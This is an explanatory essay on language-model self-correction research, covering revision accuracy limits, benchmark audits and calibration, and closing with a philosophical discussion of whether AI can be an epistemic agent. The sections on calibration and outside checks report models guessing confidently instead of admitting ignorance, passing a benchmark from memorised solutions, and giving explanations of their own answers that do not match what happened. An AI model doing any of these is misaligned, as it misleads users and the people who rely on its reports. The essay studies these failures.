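These models are now about three years behind the newest ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues thought the models changed both right and wrong answers because they could not tell them apart. That explanation is still worth testing on later models.

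### Why the same skill can help one model and harm another

Suppose that a revision keeps a right answer with probability *p* and repairs a wrong one with probability *q*. If a model's accuracy before the revision is *a*, its accuracy afterwards is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it repairs, which means that *a*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *a*)*q*. Solving for *a* gives the limit

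*q* / (1 − *p* + *q*).

If a model keeps each right answer with probability *p* = 0.95 and corrects each wrong one with probability *q* = 0.20, its accuracy approaches 0.80 over repeated rounds of revision. A model that starts with 900 right answers out of 1,000 will, on average, get 45 of them wrong after one round and correct 20 others, leaving 875 right. A model that starts with 600 will get 30 of them wrong and correct 80 others, leaving 650. Both models are equally good at revising, and with more rounds both approach 800.

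Revision therefore helps a model only if its accuracy is below its limit. This would explain how GPT-4 could become less accurate by reviewing word problems when it had already solved nearly all of them. It also explains the gains in the earlier studies. If someone who knows the answers stops the model from changing a right one, then *p* = 1, and the limit is 1 as long as the model has some chance of repairing each error.

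Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same limit, under different names for the two rates. They also worked out the path towards it. If *L* is the limit and *a*₀ the accuracy at the start, the accuracy after *t* rounds is

*L* − (*p* − *q*)ᵗ(*L* − *a*₀).

In the example, *p* − *q* is 0.75, so each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to the limit. Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round, used them to predict the next few rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models on eight sets of questions. The models, which include GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are roughly two to three years old, and the only prompt for each revision was the same question asked again. The limit is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues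 call it, only for models that start below it.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that *p* and *q* stay the same from round to round. Some errors are much easier to repair than others, so *q* will probably fall once the easy ones are gone.

### What newer models gain from a second look

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared many correction methods on models from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using about 100 questions from each of seven sources. Some intrinsic methods did well. When models criticised and rewrote their own answers, average accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent. But another intrinsic method lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 86.5 to 67.6 per cent.

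The gain on GPQA should be treated with some caution. Its questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, but the first answers averaged 18.6. This suggests that something besides poor reasoning was wrong with them, perhaps their format, and a second attempt may have fixed that.

Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and how often it made right ones wrong, so we can work out its limits. They tested two methods. In one, the model checks its draft by writing and answering questions about it. In the other, it searches for outside evidence. The questions came from GPQA, AQUA (algebra) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

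| Questions | First answer | Limit with own checks | Limit with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32% | 80% | 85% |
| AQUA | 81% | 82% | 92% |
| HotpotQA | 88% | 89% | 92% |

On the two easier sets, Claude's own checks could barely improve its first answers, while searching could improve them somewhat. The limits for GPQA are probably much too high. A model that gets two thirds of the questions wrong must lack the knowledge to answer many of them, and repeatedly reviewing its answers won't provide that knowledge.

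External feedback did not always help, and one method that used outside tools lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by nine points. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained little from most methods. Tie and colleagues attribute this to checks that these models already make while they reason. The newest models in the benchmark date from early 2025, more than a year and a half behind the frontier.

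Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, came closer to it. They mostly tested models from the second half of 2025, about a year older than today's best. They expected self-correction to work best where answers are easy to check, and their clearest case was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding the values can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list.

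The results fit the two-rate model well. The rates and limits below follow from the shares of answers that Stav and colleagues report as repaired, spoiled or unchanged. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | First answer | *p* | *q* | Limit | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 89% | 65.0% |
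| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 34% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 0.73 | 0.16 | 37% | 35.4% |

Claude Haiku changed no correct answers to wrong ones on SAT, but on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks more than a third of its correct answers became wrong and its accuracy fell slightly.

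A small overall gain can hide the loss of many correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku's score rose from 11.0 to 13.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Haiku lost more than three quarters of the answers it had originally got right, but made up for them with right answers to other questions. This looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. Similarly, in Codenames, a game in which a player gives one-word clues, Haiku changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

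Within BBEH, the models tended to gain more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65), as Stav and colleagues had expected. Two language models had rated how checkable each task was, so the figure is only a rough guide.

However, a model can fail to correct itself even when its answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers to make 24, and simple arithmetic shows whether a solution works. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, found that DeepSeek-R1 solved 84.7 per cent of these puzzles at first but only 52.0 per cent after criticising and revising its solutions. It kept only 55 per cent of its initially correct answers. The model either did not check its solutions properly or did not use the results.

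Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the problem in general terms, listing the given quantities and rules, before trying again. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 38.8 to 87.8 per cent on the Game of 24, and from 30 to 54 per cent on average across five tasks. DeepSeek-R1 gained only three points on average. Some of this improvement may come from solving the problem again with a clearer description rather than from finding an error. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that a better first instruction worked better than self-correction in a writing task.

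### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model might correct an error by noticing that something is wrong, finding the faulty step, and then fixing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these abilities separately in GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a DeepSeek chat model, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 flagged 82 per cent of its incorrect solutions as wrong but corrected only 27 per cent. Claude flagged only 10 per cent but corrected 29 per cent when asked to check its work. It must have corrected many errors that it had not flagged when asked to judge its solutions, presumably by solving the problems again.

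Li's detection figures come only from wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100 per cent, so GPT-3.5 may have been prone to calling solutions wrong rather than good at spotting errors. For the same reason, the repair figures give *q* but not *p*, so they don't show how many right answers each model would have spoiled.

DeepSeek's model was the most accurate of the three and repaired the smallest share of its errors, about 17 per cent. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox, and suggests that a strong model's few errors are deeper, for example because it has misunderstood the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) repeats the finding with little qualification, but the 17 per cent figure is based on 5 repairs out of 30 errors. The true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 35 per cent, a range that includes the rates of the other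 two models. The evidence about the types of error is also weak, because each model classified its own mistakes.

The results over three rounds are more suggestive. If GPT-3.5 had repaired 27 per cent of its remaining errors each time, it would have repaired 61 per cent in total, and it repaired 68. Claude came about as close to its prediction. DeepSeek's model was predicted to repair 42 per cent but repaired only 20. It apparently could not repair most of its errors in any round, as one would expect if *q* falls once the easy errors are gone. Thirty errors is still a small sample, and all three models are far behind current ones.

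Small models have trouble correcting their errors even after being shown the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Whenever a model got an arithmetic or logic question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked it to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then retried the question with this hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong and so could not turn right answers into wrong ones. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, partly because the models drifted into repetition or invented extra parts of the problem.

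Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the answer is unlikely to succeed without it. This is plausible but not certain, because writing a useful hint is a separate skill, and a model might be able to repair its solution without being able to describe what was missing. Models of this size are also much weaker than the leading ones, so we can't infer much about the leading models from their results.

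### Catching an error in the middle of an answer

In the cases so far, the model finishes its answer before anyone asks it to check. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and can correct themselves along the way. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of self-correction. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, and the first model continued as if it had written everything itself.

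In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered solution multiplied her normal rate by 1.5 instead, giving $15. Llama 3.3 70B continued from that point, wrote that the problem had given 1.2, and corrected the overtime rate to $12.

The seven models varied widely. The figures below are the shares of GSM8K problems that some of them solved with their reasoning left unchanged and with it altered.

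| Model | Undisturbed | With an error inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ had both been trained to reason at length. R1 recovered almost completely, even when the altered reasoning came from another model. QwQ solved only 24.0 per cent of the problems when the reasoning came from another model, apparently because it started checking itself only when the reasoning was in its own style. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so R1 is the best guide to what models can do now.

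A language model can often find an error inserted into a solution more easily than one it made itself. If a solution says 1.5 where the question says 1.2, the model only has to compare the two numbers. But if the model misunderstood the question when solving it, the same misunderstanding may affect its check.

Models are also better at correcting other people. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models without special reasoning training the same errors in two forms, either as something the user had written or as the beginning of the model's own answer. A model that readily tells a user that 1 + 1 is not 3 may leave the same mistake alone in its own text. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

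1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors attributed to the user, but from only 28 of the same errors attributed to itself, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The 14 models averaged 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

The errors were identical, so these models did not lack the knowledge to correct them. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui thinks the training examples are the cause. Most examples in ordinary collections lack words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", because people rarely leave false starts in answers written as examples. Collections written by reasoning models contain many such words. Training on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by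 76 per cent.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, every answer in the main test contains an error, so a model that wrote "Wait" after every answer would do well, but it might also change correct answers to wrong ones. Second, when Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

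### Calibration and guessing

A model would change fewer right answers to wrong ones if it could accurately estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. Someone who gives every statement in a true-or-false quiz a 50 per cent probability of being true is perfectly calibrated if half of them are true, but those probabilities don't help in choosing the answers.

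Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models often state falsehoods with confidence. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from another's. If a birthday appears in the text only once, or never, the model has little information about it, but it has learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong at this stage will be at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear exactly once,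 it should get at least about 20 per cent wrong.

The idea behind this goes back to Turing, who found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly a fifth. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text is a sign of how many are missing from it.

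Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know has a one in 365 chance of a point if it guesses at random, and no chance if it admits ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who train and choose models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

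They propose that tests should state a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has confidence *c* in its answer, it can expect to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by giving it, and 0 by saying "I don't know". Multiplying the expected score by 1 − *t* gives *c* − *t*, so answering pays only if *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent confident can then expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70 per cent confident can expect to lose 0.2.

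A model does well under this rule at every value of *t* only if its confidence is reliable. Researchers could therefore test a model's calibration by observing when it declines to answer, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass such a test.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets their account beside two others. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. In the other, false answers come from training on human ratings, because people prefer answers that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues point out that false answers are avoidable despite the proof, since a program that looks up a fixed set of questions, does sums, and otherwise says "I don't know" would never state a falsehood of this kind. Such a program would leave many questions unanswered.

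The evidence about calibration is mixed. Early work, from 2022 and 2023, tested models on multiple-choice questions. Large models could judge fairly well whether their answers were right. GPT-4 was well calibrated after its first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. The October 2026 case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports miscalibrated confidence in six frontier models that had to judge an author's age from a piece of writing. It also reports that a model's explanation of its mistake could be inconsistent with that model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions. This one unusual task cannot establish that current models are badly calibrated in general, but it does show that good calibration on school-style questions may not carry over to other tasks, and that a convincing account of an error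 is poor evidence that the model has understood it.

### When the outside check is wrong

External feedback usually gives a model a better chance of correcting its errors than its own judgement does, but a test or a reviewer can be wrong too. For a long time, developers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare how well their models could program. A model proposes a change to some code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem.

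The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of the set that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. The share is probably lower among the remaining 362, which models failed less often.

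A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84 per cent. The faulty tests would do more harm if a model used them as feedback, because it might write a correct solution, fail the test, and replace the solution with one that passed. For such problems *p* could be close to zero, even if the model's own judgement was excellent.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model could pass by reproducing a memorised solution it could not have worked out. OpenAI concluded that the set no longer measured programming ability well, and in September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

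Formal proofs are a much stricter check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, whose kernel checks every step. The model can try again whenever the kernel rejects a proof, and it need not revise a proof that the kernel has accepted. Repeated attempts can therefore only add correct results, apart from rare faults in the kernel or the computer. The model will still fail on some problems, but the kernel will reject its faulty proofs. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement says what the manuscript claims.

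The manuscripts without formal proofs don't have this protection. OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. They may well be mostly correct, and the accepted Lean proofs are some evidence that the model is good at mathematics. But a model might formalise the easier results more often, so its success with those could make the others look more reliable than they are. Until someone formalises them, mathematicians will have to read the arguments line by line, as they did with Kempe's proof.

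## Can a machine be an epistemic agent?

Suppose a research group gives a language model a computer and access to a shared notebook, and asks it to look for patterns in the prime numbers. The model works out *n*² + *n* + 41 for every *n* from 0 to 9, gets a prime each time (41, 43, 47, 53 and so on), and writes in the notebook that the formula always produces primes. Then, without anyone asking, it writes a program to test the first hundred values. The test fails at *n* = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The model withdraws its claim and adds a rule to the instructions it reads before each task: look for a proof before claiming anything about every number. (A current model would probably recognise this formula, but the example is easy to check.)

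A person who finds and corrects an error in their own beliefs is exercising epistemic agency, the capacity to form, assess and revise one's own beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what else this capacity involves, and so about whether a machine that corrects its own errors has it. None of their accounts requires certainty, so a machine that can be certain of nothing might still be an epistemic agent.

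Epistemic agency in the full sense requires beliefs of one's own, but some authors use the term in a weaker sense. In *AI as an Epistemic Agent*, Arico argues that AI systems are epistemic agents because they help to discover, check and communicate findings. He grants that they lack intentionality, meaning that their states are not really about anything, and claims only that they have an active role in producing knowledge.

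### Control over one's beliefs

In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) starts from a definition of epistemic agency as the control that agents may exercise over their beliefs. This control cannot mean choosing beliefs at will, or people would not be epistemic agents either. Someone offered £1,000 to believe that 1,681 is prime can say that it is, but she can't make herself believe it.

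Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, discusses this and other reasons for doubting that people have epistemic agency. One of the others is that belief is a state, like being tall, rather than an action, like running. She replies that sitting in a chair is also a state, but it involves a person's agency in a way that height doesn't. People also judge, assert and inquire, so a sceptic about belief would still have to explain why these aren't exercises of epistemic agency.

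Simion's main argument is that people criticise one another for bad beliefs, and usually respond to criticism by giving reasons instead of protesting that they had no choice. She takes this as overwhelming evidence that people are responsible for their beliefs, and thinks they could not be responsible without agency. The argument does not easily apply to the model. If the model's first notebook entry misleads a colleague, the colleague may well complain about the model, but perhaps only as she would complain about a faulty product.

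If the model has beliefs, it presumably can't choose them at will any more than a person can. But it does have some control over its inquiries, since it ran a test that nobody had requested and changed its entry when the test failed. Coeckelbergh writes about how AI systems affect people's control over their beliefs, and leaves open whether the systems are epistemic agents themselves.

### Responding to reasons

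Many philosophers explain epistemic agency in terms of responsiveness to reasons rather than control. On this view, an epistemic agent is someone who can act in ways at least minimally responsive to evidence. Agency then comes in degrees, which explains why we blame adults more than three-year-olds for unjustified claims. Simion notes that the view also explains why she is an epistemic agent and her thermometer isn't. A thermometer's reading changes with the temperature, but it can't take account of evidence that the reading is wrong.

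The model seems to do better, because it gave up its claim when shown the number 1,681, which is a conclusive reason to do so. But if it withdraws a claim whenever a user objects, it may be responding to pressure and not to evidence. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility covers what an agent would do in other possible situations. The process behind an action must recognise reasons in a fairly regular pattern across those situations, and in at least one of them it must lead the agent to act differently because of a sufficient reason. With people, we mostly have to guess what they would have done. Engineers can return the model to its state before the test and run it again with a passed test, a failed test or a groundless objection. This condition may therefore be easier to check in a machine than in a person.

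Simion thinks that the responsiveness view gives the wrong result when people reason badly. Her example is George, who ignores evidence when it comes from women. He believes what Dan, a known liar, tells him, although Anna, an expert, says the opposite. George's belief doesn't respond to the evidence, so on this view it doesn't express his epistemic agency, even though the failure is clearly his own.

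She proposes a more minimal account, on which an action is an exercise of someone's epistemic agency if epistemic norms govern the action and the person has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons those norms generate. A concert pianist under water still has the capacity to play, but her situation obstructs it. A prisoner who confesses falsely after prolonged psychological torture can still respond to evidence in general, but her condition blocks that capacity, so the confession is not an exercise of her epistemic agency. A liar has no such obstruction, so a lie is an exercise of epistemic agency, though a bad one. George's bias obstructs his capacity, but he is responsible for the result because he acquired the bias through his own fault.

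Simion writes about people, and claims agency for them in the full sense. If her account applied to the model, even its first, careless claim could be an exercise of agency, since nothing prevented it from running the longer test first. Some models correct an error in a user's text but overlook the same error in their own. On her account, these models would have the capacity, but their training would partly obstruct it.

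It is harder to say whether epistemic norms govern the model's notebook entry. If the entry is an assertion, the model should not have made it based on only ten cases. If it is just text that people treat as an assertion, the norms apply to whoever passes it on.

### Does reflection add anything?

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is true because she formed it through a reliable competence. She has reflective knowledge when she can also see that belief as reliably formed. A birdwatcher who recognises warblers accurately without knowing how has animal knowledge. If she also knows which cues she relies on and how often she is right, she has reflective knowledge. According to *Reflection and Agency in Reflective Knowledge*, Sosa thinks reflection makes a person's beliefs more coherent and easier to defend.

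The model's new rule suggests a little reflection, because it makes sense only if the old method was unreliable. But what a model writes about its reasoning may not describe what happened inside it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that current models sometimes produce a plausible explanation for an answer that was already determined. If the model stopped generalising from ten cases in its later work, that would be better evidence of reflection.

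Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection has the special role that many philosophers give it. In *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, he argues that people distrust their unreflective beliefs until these are shown to be sound but trust their reflective ones until these are shown to be mistaken, and that neither attitude is justified. Reflection is a psychological process like any other, sometimes reliable and sometimes not. Sometimes it hardly affects what a person believes, even when she thinks it does.

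Suppose a manager worries that she rejected a candidate out of prejudice. She thinks it over and concludes that her reasons were excellent, but the same prejudice may have selected those reasons. Reflection would then protect her original belief from correction. Kornblith also argues that if every belief needed a reflective belief to approve it, each reflective belief would need another, much like the regress of checks.

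Kornblith accepts that reflection can make people more reliable in some important circumstances. Perrine (2014), in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, defends Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge, arguing that Sosa can answer the charges that reflective knowledge is neither better than animal knowledge nor different in kind. Other critics point out that Kornblith's evidence concerns people reflecting alone, and that people who examine one another's reasons may do better.

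Still, Kornblith seems right that reflecting on a belief can't make up for what the belief lacks unless the reflection is itself reliable. Some language models became less accurate when they reviewed their answers. In the prime-number case, a calculation exposed the error, and the reflection came afterwards. If Kornblith is right, a machine could be an epistemic agent without being able to reflect, and writing fluently about its own reliability might not make it one.

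### Davidson on belief and error

A more basic objection is that machines have no beliefs to revise. Donald Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be wrong. The blog Notes from the Wired retells his example of someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket, feels for it and finds nothing. He is surprised because he notices that his belief was wrong. A dog can be startled by a loud noise without noticing anything of the kind.

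Davidson concluded that thought requires language. The university course notes *Donald Davidson* suggest reading his argument as a defence of Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect his master to beat him but cannot expect his master to beat him tomorrow. Davidson's conclusion is hard to accept for animals. A dog that chases a cat and then barks up the wrong tree seems to believe something false, whether or not it has the concept of a false belief. Davidson's reasoning may also support only a weaker requirement, because a creature might be able to interpret others without a full concept of belief.

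Unlike a dog, a language model can write, "I thought the formula always gave primes, but I was wrong." The sentence doesn't prove that the model has the concept of error. A spreadsheet can change a cell from TRUE to FALSE when a test fails, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. One could ask the model what a colleague will think if she has seen only the first notebook entry. If it predicts that she still believes the formula works, and warns her, it is distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. But it might have learned to do this by imitating similar cases in its training text.

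Davidson also came to think that thoughts have definite content only if the thinker interacts with another creature and a world they share. The model exchanges messages with colleagues about a subject they can all check, but it is debatable whether this is enough. If Davidson is right and the model lacks the concept of error, it has no beliefs and cannot be an epistemic agent in the full sense, however useful its work is.

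### Judgment and understanding

Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that a proof of correctness cannot show that a program's model fits the world, later distinguished reckoning from judgment. In his 2019 book *Reckoning and Judgment*, he uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers, including deep learning systems, excel. His employer, the University of Toronto, summarises his account of judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith argued in the book that AI was nowhere near capable of such judgment.

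The prime-number case hardly tests for judgment, because it is almost entirely reckoning. Suppose instead that the model had declared a drug safe for the kidneys, and found its mistake after a hospital had started using the drug. A responsible pharmacologist would correct the notebook, but would also worry about the patients and phone the hospital. Developers could train a model to send a warning, but on Smith's view that would presumably not be judgment unless the model was committed to protecting the patients, and it is unclear what behaviour would show such a commitment.

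Smith wrote before today's language models, so his assessment of what AI could do is out of date. His distinction may still be right, but judgment is a demanding requirement for epistemic agency. Many people form and revise their beliefs without much ethical commitment, and a careless gossip is still an epistemic agent, though a poor one.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue against scholars who would treat a highly accurate AI system as an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs by the intellectual abilities that produce them. They argue that an expert must understand the subject and have certain intellectual abilities, and that AI systems meet neither condition. IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, says that this applies to language models too, though AI can have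 a weak kind of authority in some contexts. Ferrario and colleagues think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own work can form a hybrid agent with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. In that case, the AI system is only part of an epistemic agent.

Tests can partly show whether the model understands its mistake. It may know that the formula fails at 40 without knowing why. The formula can be written as *n*(*n* + 1) + 41, so when *n* is 40 it gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41. The same reasoning shows that *n*² + *n* + 17 must fail at *n* = 16, where it gives 289, or 17 × 17. If a student worked this out unaided, a teacher would normally say that the student understood the problem. Anyone who denies that a model understands it after doing the same should explain what the model lacks.

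Most epistemic agents aren't experts, so the model wouldn't need to be one to qualify. Epistemic authority may require neither expertise nor agency. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. Lange (2025) holds in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems are authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users, and that their outputs should then replace the users' own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Both papers give AI a role in producing knowledge without requiring it to have beliefs. A user who deferred in this way to the model's first notebook entry would have been misled, but Lange's view applies only to systems that have been shown to be more reliable than their users.

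### Who answers for the claim?

Scientists constantly depend on work they can't check. A biologist who uses a colleague's statistics without the training to verify them has to trust that the colleague was careful and honest. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. For example, people rely on a bridge but trust the engineers who built it. Trust in this sense is appropriate only toward someone who can be held accountable.

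Scientific instruments usually fit this picture. A scientist may not understand her microscope, but she can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that many AI applications don't fit the picture. Their calculations are too fast and complicated for anyone, including the developers, to follow, so nobody can take fully informed responsibility for the results. The application can't take responsibility either. She describes a small, colourful patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. The researchers who designed it weren't entirely sure why it works.

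Koskinen considers the view that such applications are "epistemic quasi-agents", which have a role in producing knowledge but lack full agency. Scientists depend on them as they previously depended only on people, but the applications lack the moral side of agency that makes trust possible. She also considers whether a scientist and an application could together form a larger agent, with the scientist taking responsibility. The scientist would notice if the application classified a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake and would not be able to trace its cause. The same difficulty applies to the hybrid agents that Ferrario and colleagues propose.

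One might object that human brains are opaque too. Koskinen replies that scientists accept a claim because of a justification others can examine, not because of what happened in somebody's brain, and that an image classifier may be unable to provide such a justification. This is convincing for image classifiers, but it doesn't apply to the prime-number case. Anyone can check that 41 × 41 is 1,681, and so can accept the model's retraction without trusting the model. The same is true of a formal proof that a kernel has checked. Koskinen's argument still holds when there is no justification that others can check, and making the system more accurate would not answer it.

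Koskinen's argument is about trust, however, and a person can be an epistemic agent before anyone should trust her with scientific work. A young child revises her beliefs all the time but can't answer for a laboratory result. The argument therefore rules out machine agency only on accounts of agency that include answerability.

### The case for machine agency

Functional accounts identify a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. A belief, for example, is a state that evidence produces, that guides action, and that contrary evidence can remove. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses the term "cognition thesis" for the idea that cognition can emerge from many structurally different systems if they are arranged in the right way. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further, arguing that a machine could have a conscious, intelligent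 mind if its inputs and outputs were organised like those of a human brain, whatever its internal structure. He is defending the possibility of full agency, and thinks we are closer to building such machines than most people realise.

On a simple functional account, the model believed its claim about primes because it formed the claim from ten calculations, would have used it in later work, and dropped it after a counterexample. Critics can reply that real beliefs have many more connections, for example to perception and desire. How many of these connections a functional account should require is an open question, and requiring more would exclude more machines.

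The most ambitious claim about existing systems comes from Cappelen and Dever (2025), who argue in *Going Whole Hog* that sophisticated language models such as ChatGPT are full cognitive agents with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. In a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes, they describe ChatGPT as "on par with humans". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats this breadth as unusual, since most writers argue about one mental capacity or class of mental states at a time.

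Cappelen and Dever give what they call an evidential defence, rather than a functional one, which starts from what the models can be observed to do. ChatGPT answers questions, answering a question normally involves knowing things, and knowing something involves believing it. They reject arguments of the form "it is just a program that predicts words", since an accurate description of a system's parts doesn't show that the system has no beliefs. They also argue that errors don't rule out agency, because people make many of the same errors. They leave consciousness out of the discussion.

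The point about errors seems right, and the prime-number case supports it, because the model could not have corrected a mistake without first making one. The first step is more doubtful. A sceptic can say that ChatGPT produces text that people use as answers, and that it answers questions only in the sense that a calculator does. Cappelen and Dever would have to explain why ChatGPT literally answers questions but a calculator doesn't, or accept that the calculator has beliefs too.

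Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, avoid the question of belief. They distinguish a narrow sense of epistemic agency, reflecting on and changing one's own beliefs, from a broad sense, changing what other people know or how they evaluate evidence. They say it is disputed whether AI systems are agents in the narrow sense, and they cite Cappelen and Dever among the doubters, although those two argue that language models do have beliefs. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue goals such as knowledge or the avoidance of error without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information environment around it.

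This definition is useful for deciding which systems need oversight, because a system can mislead millions of people whether or not it believes what it says. But a system could meet both conditions and never correct a mistake. Marchal and colleagues address this separately, saying that a *trustworthy* agent must also be competent, open to being proved wrong, and disposed to revise its beliefs. The model in the example meets both conditions of the definition, since it tested its claim without being asked and its notebook entries affect what the group believes.

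### The retraction case, condition by condition

| Condition | Does the model meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing beliefs at will | No | People can't do this either |
| Control over inquiry | Yes | It ran a test nobody had requested and acted on the result |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Yes, if reruns confirm it | It withdrew the claim after a counterexample, but might also yield to groundless objections |
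| Unobstructed capacity to respond to epistemic norms | Undecided | It has the capacity, but its entry may not count as an assertion |
| Reflection on its own reliability | Undecided | Its new rule may not affect how it works |
| Concept of error | Undecided | It can describe its mistake, but may only be imitating people |
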